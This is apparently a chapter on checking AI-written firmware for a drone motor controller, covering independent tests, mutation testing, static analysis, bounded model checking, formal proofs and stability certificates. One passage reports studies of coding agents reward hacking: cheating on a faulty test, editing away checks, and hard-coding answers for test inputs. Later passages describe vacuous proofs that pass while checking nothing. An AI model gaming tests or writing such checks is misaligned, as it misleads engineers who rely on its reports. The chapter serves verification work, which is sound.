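Agents also use mocks, which are stand-ins for real parts, more often. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. In firmware, a mock current sensor returns whatever its author believes the real sensor returns, so a test that uses the mock can't reveal that the belief is wrong.

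### Separate authors can fail together

Giving the tests to a different author helps only if the two authors make different mistakes. The classic evidence, from 1986, concerns programs, not tests. Some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and then taking a vote among the outputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write, from one specification, a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished.

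The researchers then ran a million more tests. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, and in two of those tests eight failed together. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 joint failures. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They also warned that the result might not carry over to other programs.

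Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They had 23 models write programs from the same specification in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry test. These programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common shared fault, which appeared across vendors and languages, was geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

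Voting still helped by removing the errors of individual programs, though it left the errors they shared. The average number of failures fell from 387 per million for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times.

Models also make the same mistakes outside programming. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models scored below the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors. A second model is still useful for writing tests, but agreement between two models is much weaker evidence than it looks.

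### Separating the tests from the code

The most direct remedy is to write the tests from the requirements before the code exists, or at least without seeing it. The author can be a person or a separate model in a fresh conversation. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) compared tests written by the builder, the agent that wrote the code, with tests written by the same model in a fresh conversation. The study used three small web-style services and 46 seeded bugs, which are bugs deliberately added to working code. The builder's tests detected 85% of the bugs. The model in a fresh conversation detected 95% when it first wrote tests from the specification and then added more after reading the code. The builder wrote correct code in every run, but its tests left some subtle interactions unchecked.

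A verifier from another vendor detected only 85%. It used just over half as many tokens (the units of text that providers bill for), so it may have been less thorough or less capable. One pair of models is too few to tell whether mixing vendors helps.

The model used up to 126,000 tokens per run, which is inexpensive. Sorting out wrong tests is the larger burden. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote test suites from a specification alone, and the correct human-written program passed them in only 30% to 56% of cases. Sion and April found that at most 2.3% of individual tests were wrong. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because if 2% of tests are wrong, a suite of 40 has a better than even chance of containing at least one wrong test. Someone has to decide for each failure whether the code or the test is at fault. This work is useful because many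 disputes result from an unclear requirement. Writing the tests first, from the specification, raised at least one open question about it in 91% of runs.

A separate test author still works from the same requirements document. If R6 has the wrong temperature, the code and the tests will both use it, and the tests won't catch the error.

The next step is to stop the coding agent from changing the tests. In ordinary work, agents don't seem to weaken tests often. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that code changes made with agents more often added tests, while changes made by people alone more often modified or deleted them. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four agents removed 101 lines of checks from existing tests over 504 steps, but an agent's version of the tests never passed when the original tests failed.

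The risk is greater when an agent cannot pass a test honestly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by using forbidden tricks. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 did. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even after it saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, and reported the faulty test instead. Instructions for a coding agent should therefore explain how to report a test that looks wrong, and should not present passing the tests as the goal.

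A simple way to lock the tests is to keep them outside the agent's workspace and use a clean copy for the official run. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) reports that, in experiments with older models, making tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but not from writing code that recognises a test's inputs and returns the expected answer. Hiding the tests stopped nearly all cheating, but it made agents less successful at tasks that could be solved without cheating, because they lost useful feedback.

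A sensible compromise is to show the agent some tests and hold back others, especially those that combine requirements, such as a test in which a hot motor (R6) also stops receiving commands (R5). *SpecBench* (2026) found that leading agents passed nearly all visible tests but fewer of the hidden ones that combined the same features. The gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. Sion and April suggest that when a hidden test fails, the agent should be given the input, the observed behaviour and the broken requirement, but not the test itself. The drawback of locking the tests is that a person or a separate model has to correct any that are wrong.

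Seeded bugs are also used in mutation testing, which checks whether a set of tests would detect a fault. A tool or an engineer makes one small change to the code, runs all the tests, and records whether any of them fails. For the motor controller, one change might reverse the sign of the current error and another might lengthen the 250 ms in R5 to 2,500 ms. The mutation score is the share of changes that the tests detect, excluding changes that do not affect behaviour, such as a different starting value for a variable that the code overwrites before using it.

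Every change needs a full test run, so 200 changes at three minutes each take ten hours on one computer. That is practical in simulation but slow on a test bench with real hardware. Simple automatic changes can also make the tests look better than they are. In Sion and April's study, the builder's tests had a median mutation score of 95% but caught only 85% of the subtler seeded bugs. A better set of seeded bugs for firmware includes at least one from each of the ten defect classes.

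A bug that no test catches can also point to a missing requirement. Nothing in R1 to R8 specifies which way the propeller turns. If someone seeds a bug that swaps two windings and reverses the motor, every test based on those eight requirements could still pass, and the drone would flip over at take-off. But if neither the requirements nor the code deals with a propeller jammed at start-up, seeding bugs won't reveal the omission, because seeding can only change code that exists.

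## Static analysis and proof of the source code

A test runs the program on inputs that someone chose, so it can miss a fault that appears only after 100,000 cycles or with one unusual combination of sensor readings. Static analysis examines the source code without running it. The simplest tools check each line against a list of rules, and the most demanding ones prove that a property holds for every possible input. Stronger guarantees take more work because the engineer has to write down what the code should do and what the tool may assume about the hardware.

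### An integrator that overflows

The motor controller's current loop adds up the errors of past cycles, as proportional-integral control requires. Firmware often stores such a sum in fixed-point form, as a whole number of some small unit:

```c
int32_t integral = 0;                // 65,536 units = 1 V

void update_integral(int32_t error)  // sensor counts, 50 per ampere
{
    integral += 400 * error;
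}
```

The sensor's readings run from 0 to 4,095, so the error lies between −4,095 and 4,095. A single cycle can therefore change the sum by at most 400 × 4,095 = 1,638,000.

A signed 32-bit variable holds numbers up to 2,147,483,647. If a weak battery leaves the current 1 A below its target, the sum grows by 20,000 per cycle and exceeds this limit after 5.4 seconds. With the largest possible error, it overflows in cycle 1,312, after 66 milliseconds. On most processors the sum then jumps to a large negative number, and the command switches from full forward voltage to full reverse. A test in which the current quickly reaches its target doesn't trigger this overflow.

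### Coding rules

C leaves the meaning of some constructs undefined or up to the compiler. MISRA C is a set of rules that restricts programmers to a safer subset of the language. According to MISRA (2025), the consortium behind it, the rules help programmers avoid these constructs and others that don't do what they seem to do. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires such a subset, together with analysis tools, where a language alone does not meet the standard's criteria.

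A rule checker needs little from the user beyond the source code and the compiler settings. Among the ten earlier defect examples, it would flag the print call in the control loop, because MISRA C bans the standard input and output functions. It would also flag the definition of the wrong PWM register, because MISRA C advises against turning a number into a memory address. But firmware has to do that to reach its registers, so the checker gives the same warning for every correct definition. An engineer who approves all these warnings as justified exceptions, which MISRA calls deviations, also approves the wrong address.

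The integrator's overflow breaks MISRA C's general ban on undefined behaviour, but a checker that examines only syntax would miss it. MISRA warns that compliance does not ensure error-free software. Its guidance on generated code concerns tools that translate control diagrams into C. It holds their output to criteria similar to those for hand-written code because these tools can also produce undefined constructs. The same reasoning applies to AI-written code.

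### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation calculates the range of values each variable can have at each point in the program. In the integrator, the sum starts at 0, lies within ±1,638,000 after one cycle and within ±3,276,000 after two. Following every further cycle would take too long, so the tool soon replaces the growing range with the widest possible range. It is valid for any number of cycles, but it includes sums that would overflow at the next addition, so the tool reports a possible overflow.

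The repair is to limit the sum to what the 24 V supply can deliver, which is 24 × 65,536 = 1,572,864 units:

```c
#define LIMIT 1572864                // 24 V
integral = clamp(integral + 400 * error, -LIMIT, LIMIT);
```

The range now stops growing after the first cycle. Even before the limit takes effect, the sum is at most 1,572,864 + 1,638,000 = 3,210,864, far below the maximum, so the warning disappears. The limit also stops the wind-up described earlier.

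A sound analyser never misses an error of the kinds it covers, such as overflow, division by zero and access outside an array. In 2003, Astrée, a sound analyser for C, showed that the 132,000-line primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 was free of such errors. The user has to supply the input ranges and describe the processor, including its word length. If a range is wrong, the result is unreliable and the analyser gives no warning.

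Analysis that covers every run also produces false alarms. Suppose another routine adds up 100 current readings, computes their average and resets the sum to zero. The sum never exceeds 409,500 because a counter stops the addition after 100 readings. A tool that tracks the sum and the counter separately doesn't account for this limit, so it warns of an overflow. If an engineer needs 20 minutes to check one warning, 300 warnings take 100 hours, and the engineer may dismiss a real one. A coding agent can sort the warnings, but a comment that suppresses a warning can also hide a real fault, so a person should review every suppression the agent adds.

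### Bounded model checking

A bounded model checker searches for a run that breaks a stated condition within a fixed number of steps. CBMC and ESBMC do this for C. As Wang and colleagues note, both can look for overflows and data races by themselves, but someone has to write an assertion for anything specific to the project. For the faulty integrator, the assertion and its surroundings look like this:

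```c
while (1) {
    int32_t error = nondet_int();             // any whole number
    assume(error >= -4095 && error <= 4095);  // range of the sensor
    int64_t next = (int64_t)integral + 400 * error;
    assert(next >= INT32_MIN && next <= INT32_MAX);
    integral = (int32_t)next;
}
```

The code computes the new sum in 64 bits, where it can't overflow, and the assertion requires the result to fit into 32. With a bound of 10, the tool replaces the loop with ten copies of its body and gives the variables in each copy their own names. The result is a set of equations for the sums *s* and the errors *e*:

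$$s_0 = 0, \qquad s_k = s_{k-1} + 400\,e_k, \qquad -4095 \le e_k \le 4095 \qquad (k = 1, \dots, 10)$$

A solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of conditions, then looks for errors that push some sum outside the 32-bit range. After 10 cycles the sum is at most 16,380,000, less than 1% of the maximum, so the solver finds nothing and the tool reports success even though the code is faulty. The same happens with 1,311 copies, but with 1,312 the solver finds a run of large errors that overflows the sum. The tool prints this run as a counterexample, which an engineer can replay as a test.

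Ten cycles of this loop last half a millisecond. CBMC can add a check that fails if the loop could continue past the bound, as an endless control loop always can. Switching the check off removes this failure from the report, so a reviewer who reads "verification successful" needs to know the bound and convert it to time.

Raising the bound eventually makes the solver run out of time or memory, because each copy contains everything a real controller does in one pass of the loop. Reaching the moment when the microsecond clock returns to zero, after 71.6 minutes, would take 86 million copies.

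False alarms are rarer here than in abstract interpretation because every failure comes with concrete inputs, but some of those inputs may be impossible on the real device. Without the `assume` line, for example, the tool would report an overflow in the first cycle, caused by an error of two billion counts. The engineer has to study the counterexample and add the missing assumption, and each assumption narrows what the result covers.

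### Invariants and contracts

An invariant is a condition that holds before and after every cycle, so it can cover a run of any length. For the repaired integrator, the invariant is

$$-1{,}572{,}864 \le s \le 1{,}572{,}864$$

The proof is by induction. The sum starts at 0, which satisfies the condition. If the condition holds at the start of a cycle, the addition gives a number with a magnitude of at most 3,210,864, which fits into 32 bits, and the limit brings it back into the range. The condition therefore holds after every cycle, however long the drone flies. A model checker can confirm the inductive step with a single copy of the loop body if it considers every starting sum in the range instead of only 0.

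Finding the right invariant is often the hard part. "The sum fits into 32 bits" is also true of the repaired code, but it is too weak for induction. It allows a cycle to start at 2,147,000,000, a value the real program never reaches, and that cycle could overflow. The tool then reports a failure in correct code, and someone has to find the tighter invariant.

Deductive proof applies the same idea to a whole program. The engineer gives each function a contract, which states what must be true when the function starts and what the function then guarantees. Frama-C, a set of analysis tools for C, accepts contracts in special comments:

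```c
/*@ requires -LIMIT <= integral <= LIMIT;
    requires -4095 <= error <= 4095;
    assigns  integral;
    ensures  -LIMIT <= integral <= LIMIT; */
void update_integral(int32_t error);
```

The tool proves that if the `requires` conditions hold when the function is called, the `ensures` condition holds when it returns, and that the function changes no other stored variable. Wherever another function calls `update_integral`, the tool must also prove that the error is within ±4,095. This lets engineers verify a large program one function at a time. SPARK works similarly for a restricted version of Ada, a language common in aircraft and railway software. It can first prove that a program has no runtime errors and then, if the engineer writes fuller contracts, that the program computes the right result.

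When the tool cannot prove a condition, the code may be wrong, the contract may be wrong, or the solver may need an intermediate step. Working out which takes far longer than dismissing a style warning. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), from the project behind Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof, notes that users often have to add assertions and loop invariants themselves, and that most developers have never learned the logic needed to write them.

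### Requirements checked on nine control problems

Language models can write some of these assertions. As the previous section described, Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned 58 aerospace requirements into checks in C, 46 of which matched checks written by hand. Wang and colleagues then ran ESBMC on all 58. The requirements belong to nine control problems from Lockheed Martin, including a sensor monitor, an autopilot's switching logic and a guidance algorithm. Each program is 41 to 251 lines of C generated from control diagrams.

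ESBMC reached a result for 27 of the 58 requirements, the same share as CoCoSim, a NASA tool that required engineers to link requirements to program variables by hand. But 13 of the 27 come from the switching logic, which the researchers mark as a training case for all the tools. In the four problems with the hardest arithmetic, which include a small neural network and a set of rotation matrices, ESBMC finished only 1 of 24 checks. Most of the unfinished checks ran out of solver time.

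The most useful finding is an error that CoCoSim missed. The sensor monitor receives three readings and should pass on the middle one. The code computes their average and picks the reading closest to it. When one reading was about 1.8 × 10²⁴ and the other two were close to 0 and 2, the program picked the one near 0 instead of the one near 2. Floating-point numbers have limited precision, so the computed distance from the huge average was the same for both small readings. CoCoSim missed the error because it calculated with exact fractions. The error matters even though no working sensor returns 10²⁴, because the monitor is meant to handle faulty sensors.

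An OpenAI model of the same period did worse. It yielded results for only 15 requirements, and many of its assertions failed to compile. Both models are now old, but a newer one would not make the solver faster on the difficult arithmetic.

### When AI writes the proof

Human experts used to write most of the contracts and proofs, which made the strongest methods too expensive for ordinary firmware. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would change this, because a proof is one of the few things people can accept from a model without trusting the model. If the model invents a step, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The argument is strongest for proof assistants such as Rocq and Lean, in which a small, well-studied program checks every step. Users of CBMC and Frama-C usually have to trust a much larger tool.

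Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes an October 2026 project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large amounts of random data to make it crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input could cause a crash. The proofs run to about 180 million lines of Rocq. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

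EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees cover only 239 test programs, inputs under 64 MB, and a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. If a proof of the motor's current loop had the same size limit, and the sensor delivered two bytes per cycle, the proof would cover about 27 minutes of operation. That is longer than a 20-minute flight but too short to include the clock fault at 71.6 minutes. According to OpenNET, the proofs also leave out multithreading and abnormal hardware behaviour. Both are common in firmware.

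It is much easier to specify that a program never crashes than that it applies the right voltage. Where a precise specification existed, Claude could prove more than the absence of crashes. It showed that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to its published format. A new motor controller has no such specification until someone writes its requirements.

AdaCore, which sells tools for SPARK, argues for combining AI and proof in *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, published in November 2026. Its new product, GNAT Foundry, has an AI model write SPARK code that the prover then checks. The company argues that nobody should trust AI to write code, and that a product which "proves every line" removes the need for trust. The approach is sound in principle, since the prover checks AI-written and human-written code in the same way. But the slogan overstates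 what a proof can establish, because a tool can prove every line free of runtime errors even when the contracts don't specify what the motor should do.

Models are less reliable at writing the specification. In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Formal-Verification Harnesses for the Intel TDX Module Firmware*, Wildberger (2026) had Google's Gemini write harnesses for firmware that isolates virtual machines on Intel processors. A harness is C code that sets up a function's inputs and states what must hold before and after the function runs. Experts had needed several months to write harnesses for 22 of the firmware's 109 interface functions. Gemini's harnesses usually compiled, but only two of nine configurations produced checks that a verifier could complete.

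*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports a similar gap for stronger models. In a benchmark of real distributed systems, specifications written by leading models scored near 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. When one team asked Claude to specify a particular program, it returned essentially the textbook algorithm from a paper's appendix, which passed every check but had little to do with the program. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying experts are still needed, but the benchmark supports them.

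### What a proof leaves open

The proof of the integrator would still succeed if the programmer had reversed the sign of the error. The reversed error also lies between −4,095 and 4,095, so the sum stays within its limits while the motor runs away. Detecting the reversed sign requires an additional contract, such as "if the measured current is below the request, the sum must not decrease". An agent that writes both the code and the contract can make the same mistake in both, as it can with code and tests.

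Hardware registers need their own assumptions. A tool that treats a register as ordinary memory analyses the code as if two readings in a row always return the same value, but a sensor's value can change between them. A more careful set-up lets each reading be any value the register can hold. Even then, the tool cannot check that address 0x40012C38 drives winding B and not winding A. That information is in the data sheet, and a person or a separate script has to compare the code against it.

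Interrupts cause a similar problem. The contract for `update_integral` assumes that no other code changes `integral` while the function runs. If an interrupt routine resets that variable halfway through, the proof no longer applies to the program. Some tools can model the interrupt as a second thread, but the solver then takes considerably longer. Shared data needs a separate check either way.

A proof about the source code also depends on the compiler. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes of large-scale verification because it is a realistic, optimising compiler. Tolmach and Klaus outline the method, which is to prove that the compiler translates each language construct correctly and then extend the result to whole programs by induction. This took a lot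 of work, and according to Dafny the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

CompCert is guaranteed to generate instructions that do what the source code specifies, provided that the source has no undefined behaviour, such as writing past the end of an array. An engineer must therefore rule out those errors first, for example with a sound analyser. The guarantee does not cover the last steps, in which other tools turn the instructions into the final binary.

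The alternative is to prove the binary itself, as Anthropic and Theorem did. Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that such a proof doesn't depend on a bug-free compiler and can cover programs in any language. Leip's proof covers a complete Linux program for x86, the processor type in most desktop computers. A typical motor controller uses a different processor and doesn't run Linux, so its engineers would need a formal model of their own chip.

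Showing that the current loop finishes within its 50 µs requires a separate timing analysis, because none of these proofs covers timing. Proving that the sum is bounded also doesn't show that the loop is stable, since a motor can oscillate violently while every variable stays within its range.

### Detecting a vacuous proof

A proof is vacuous if it succeeds without testing anything. The usual cause is an assumption that nothing can satisfy. Suppose an agent gets the comparison signs wrong when it writes the range of the sensor:

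```c
assume(error < -4095 && error > 4095);   // no number does both
```

If no run can satisfy the assumptions, every assertion after them holds, including false ones. To detect this, a reviewer puts `assert(false)` right after the assumptions and repeats the proof, which should now fail. If it succeeds, no run reaches that line and the original proof is worthless. A second `assert(false)` at the end of the function shows whether any run gets that far. HarnessForge, the tool for which Gemini wrote its harnesses in Wildberger's study, can generate both checks.

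Impossible assumptions can be harder to spot than this one. Tolmach and Klaus describe a language model that had to translate a deliberately false statement for a proof checker. The statement was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the correct value is 45. The model declared *x* to be a natural number, and since no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, the false statement became provable.

Other proofs run the code but ask nothing of it. An agent might write this check for the faulty integrator:

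```c
integral += 400 * error;
assert(integral <= INT32_MAX);
```

The assertion can never fail, because a 32-bit variable cannot hold a larger number, even after an overflow. Using `assert(false)` doesn't expose this, since the program reaches the line normally. Instead, the reviewer can break the code on purpose, as in mutation testing, by removing the limit from the repaired integrator and repeating the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the assertion does not protect against the overflow.

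"If-then" requirements need one more check, because they are also true when the "if" part never happens. For example, R6 sets a lower current limit when the motor is hotter than 100 °C. If the harness allows only temperatures between 0 and 80 °C, any code satisfies R6. To check for this, the reviewer can add an assertion that the temperature never exceeds 100 °C. The assertion should fail, and the counterexample then shows a run in which R6 applies.

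A second language model is a weak substitute for these checks. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. Each check takes a few minutes of computer time, so a project can require its output alongside every proof. The reviewer should also ask for a list of the remaining assumptions and the evidence for each. For the integrator, the data sheet gives the sensor's range, and a search of the source code can show which other functions write to `integral`.

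## Proving that the controller stays stable and within its limits

The motor controller's code can be free of overflows and crashes and still make the motor oscillate. Whether the current settles depends on how strongly the winding responds to each command and how late the command arrives, and neither fact is in the source code. A proof of stability therefore needs equations for the plant and the delay as well as for the controller.

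### A gain that works only without delay

Suppose a coding agent sets the gain of the current loop to *K* = 3 V per ampere of error. To keep the arithmetic short, the example leaves out the integral term, the winding's resistance and the voltage the turning motor generates. A voltage *v* then changes the current by *vT/L* in one pass of the loop, where *T* is 50 µs and *L* is 100 µH. The correction in one pass, as a multiple of the error, is

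$$g = \frac{K\,T}{L} = \frac{3 \times 50}{100} = 1.5$$

If each new voltage acted at the moment of the measurement, the error would follow

$$e_{k+1} = e_k - g\,e_k = (1-g)\,e_k$$

Engineers call the factor 1 − *g* the pole of the loop. Here it is −0.5, so the current overshoots on every pass, but the error halves each time. The loop is stable for any *g* between 0 and 2.

In many motor drives, however, the new voltage takes effect one pass late. The correction then depends on the previous error:

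$$e_{k+1} = e_k - g\,e_{k-1}$$

Trying a solution of the form *e*<sub>k</sub> = *z*<sup>k</sup> turns this into a quadratic equation:

$$z^2 - z + g = 0, \qquad z = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1-4g}}{2}$$

When *g* is above 1/4, the two roots are complex, and each has magnitude √*g*. For *g* = 1.5 that is about 1.22, so the oscillation grows by about 22% per pass. The loop is stable only when *g* is below 1, so the highest usable gain drops from 4 to 2 V/A. The table shows the error after the requested current rises by 1 A.

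| Pass | Error without delay (A) | Error with one pass of delay (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.13 | −2.00 |
| 4 | 0.06 | −1.25 |
| 5 | −0.03 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 3.63 |
| 7 | −0.01 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −4.44 |

The oscillation stops growing once the command reaches the 24 V supply, at an error of 8 A. In this simple model, the current ends up swinging 12 A above and below the request, once every six passes. At a request of 20 A, the current would peak at 32 A and break R1 if the comparator did not trip first. At a request of 10 A, it stays within R1 and its average equals the request, so a test of the average current would pass.

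A simulation that applies each voltage immediately produces the results in the middle column of the table, so the faulty gain passes in every scenario. An agent that writes both the controller and the simulation can leave the delay out of both.

*From Continuous Design to Delay-Aware Discrete Synthesis* (Pozo Fortunić, Yildirim and Haddadin, 2026) derives the same quadratic for a full proportional-integral current controller, including resistance and rotation. The controller's integral term cancels the winding's slow response, leaving a single gain to choose. The paper puts the total delay at 1.5 passes or more, with one pass for the computation and half a pass because the output holds each voltage for a whole pass.

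That figure also allows a rough check by another method. If the current and the controller both worked continuously, the error would shrink at a rate of *K/L* = 30,000 per second. Such a loop tolerates a delay of up to π/2 divided by that rate, or 52 µs, but the actual delay is at least 75 µs. The extra delay a loop can tolerate is its delay margin, and *An Algebraic Approach for the Stability Analysis of BLDC Motor Controllers* (2020) examines how it depends on the proportional and integral gains. In a continuous model with no delay, every positive gain would appear stable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a continuous-time proof may not hold under slow sampling or communication delay.

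Lowering the gain to 0.5 V/A makes *g* = 0.25, the highest value at which the delayed loop does not overshoot. After a 10 A change, the error falls below 1 A in seven passes, or 0.35 ms, which is within the 0.5 ms limit in R2. The other remedy is to predict the current. *Classical Model Predictive Control of a Permanent Magnet Synchronous Motor* (2012) describes a drive that has only the previous pass's current when it computes a command, so its software uses a model of the motor to calculate the present current. Prediction allows a higher gain, but only if the inductance in the model is accurate.

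### Lyapunov functions, barriers and reachable sets

Calculating roots is enough for a simple loop with known numbers. Other methods can also handle limits, uncertain values and curved relationships. They describe the system by its state *x*, here the present and previous errors, and a function *F* that gives the state one pass later.

A loop is stable if a small enough disturbance stays small:

$$\text{for every } \varepsilon > 0 \text{ there is a } \delta > 0 \text{ such that } \|x_0\| < \delta \text{ implies } \|x_k\| < \varepsilon \text{ for all } k$$

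It is asymptotically stable if the disturbance also dies out, which is what a motor needs. A Lyapunov function proves this without calculating any future states. It resembles an energy that is zero only at rest and falls on every pass:

$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ V(F(x)) < V(x) \ \text{ for all } x \neq 0$$

For the delayed loop with *g* = 0.25, the squared error alone doesn't work, because the error is the same after the first pass as before it. This function does:

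$$V = 5e_k^2 - 2e_k e_{k-1} + e_{k-1}^2$$

Multiplying it out shows that *V* falls by *e*<sub>k</sub>² + (11/16) *e*<sub>k−1</sub>² on every pass. Checking this takes a few lines of algebra, but finding such a function for a complicated machine can take an expert days.

The function also limits how large the error can get. After a 10 A change from a settled state, *V* starts at 500, and no state with *V* ≤ 500 has an error above 11.2 A. The command therefore never exceeds 5.6 V, so the 24 V limit can be left out of the proof. If the motor generates 20 V at high speed, only 4 V remain, and the same argument covers only changes of up to about 7 A.

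Stability does not imply safety. With a gain of 1.8 V/A, *g* is 0.9 and the delayed loop is stable, but a change from 15 to 25 A makes the current peak at 33.9 A and break R1. To prove that the system never enters a forbidden state, engineers use a barrier certificate, a function *B* that separates the starting states from the forbidden ones:

$$B \ge 0 \text{ on starting states}, \quad B < 0 \text{ on forbidden states}, \quad B(x) \ge 0 \Rightarrow B(F(x)) \ge 0$$

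With the lower gain, the certificate *B* = 500 − *V* proves that the current stays below 30 A after the request changes by up to 10 A, provided that the new request is at most 18 A. The certificate fails for a request of 20 A because it allows an overshoot of 11.2 A, which never happens. A failed certificate may therefore mean only that a better one is needed.

The third method calculates the reachable set, which contains every state the system can be in after *k* passes:

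$$R_0 = \text{starting states}, \qquad R_{k+1} = \{F(x) : x \in R_k\}$$

The system is safe if none of these sets contains a forbidden state. The calculation can include uncertain values. If the inductance lies anywhere between 50 and 100 µH, for instance, an error of 10 A shrinks to between 0 and 5 A after three passes. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* that numerical reachability tools work well over short periods but lose precision over long ones. These tools also require users to trust more code than a theorem prover does, according to *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (2022).

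### Carrying the proof into the code

Feron points out in *Certifying controls and systems software* that control engineers usually stop once they have proved the equations stable, although the equations are not yet an executable program. In *Control software analysis, Part I Open-loop properties*, Feron and Alegre (2008) showed how to carry the proof through to the code. Their example program runs 100 times a second to control a mass on a spring, and it stores two variables between passes. Before and after each line, they wrote a condition that the variables must meet. The main condition, an invariant, is that the two stored variables stay inside an ellipse given by a Lyapunov function as long as the program limits its input to ±1.

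The method is sound, but the published numbers are wrong. Feron and Alegre state that neither variable can exceed 7, yet their equations take the second variable to 20 if the input stays at 1. An engineer who chose a number format based on the published bound could cause an overflow. A solver would have rejected the false condition.

Their annotated listing also reverses the signs of both output coefficients from the original program, and none of the conditions depends on those signs. On the real device, the reversed program would push the mass away from its resting position. These annotations describe only the controller, so detecting the reversal requires a proof that includes the plant. *Control software analysis, part II* (2008) extends the annotations to include it.

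Later work automated the translation. In *From Design to Implementation* (2013), the engineer enters the stability proof in the control diagram, a tool generates code with matching annotations, and a theorem prover checks them. *Verifiable Control System Development for Gas Turbine Engines* (2013) applies this method to engine control, with the annotations in the language that Frama-C reads.

The proof must also account for differences between the code and the equations. The current sensor resolves 0.02 A, so the controller cannot correct a smaller error. An engineer can therefore prove that the error enters a narrow band and stays there, but not that it reaches zero. An integrator adds another state, and when the command reaches its limit, the loop stops following the linear equations. To rule out the wind-up described earlier, the proof must either treat the limited case separately or show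 that the command never reaches its limit.

### Software and physics in one proof

KeYmaera X is a proof assistant for hybrid systems, which combine decisions made at separate moments with physics that changes continuously. The engineer describes the controller as a small program and the plant as differential equations, and the tool checks a proof that covers any number of control steps.

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) examines the part of the open-source self-driving software Autoware that steers a car along a planned path. The code was too complicated to verify directly, so Ishii's model allows any steering and acceleration that meet certain conditions, and the proof applies to every controller that obeys them. It shows that the car stays within a narrow band on its way to the next point and has the right speed if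 it arrives. The paper also proves that at least one sequence of commands gets the car there.

Ishii then ran the real code in two simulators on 163 driving tasks and checked the logs against the conditions. With tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s, the car met all the conditions in 83.9% of the recorded stretches in the simpler simulator and 77.3% in the more detailed one, and it reached its target in every one of those stretches. The proof did not apply to the rest. The logs also contained accelerations of up to 2.5 m/s², although the controller's settings should have limited them to 1 m/s², so a proof that relied on that limit would not have described the code that ran.

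KeYmaera X has long required an expert. Kabra and colleagues had GPT-5 write the proof scripts, run them in the tool, summarise what went wrong and try again. GPT-5 proved all five test problems this way, including a train's air brakes and a reactor's cooling system, while the tool's built-in automation proved none. One of the problems had taken a human expert three days. GPT-5 solved only two when it received a list of all its earlier attempts instead of a summary. The sample is small and hand-picked, but KeYmaera X checked every proof.

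The proofs use ideal numbers of unlimited size and precision. *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (2025) notes that KeYmaera X cannot natively handle Java code whose integers overflow, and gives a way to combine a KeYmaera X proof of the plant with a separate proof of the program. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes VeriPhy, which generates machine code for a protective layer around a controller and proves each step from the ideal model to the executable.

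### Certificates proposed by a language model

Certificates suit language models because they are hard to find but easy to check. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposes a Lyapunov function or barrier certificate, along with a controller if the problem needs one. The system turns the proposal into a list of conditions and first tests them at several thousand sample points. Cao and colleagues write that passing this step "provides no guarantee", because a violation can lie between the points. Solvers then look for a counterexample to each condition. If the solvers cannot settle a condition, the model writes a proof for the proof assistant Lean to check.

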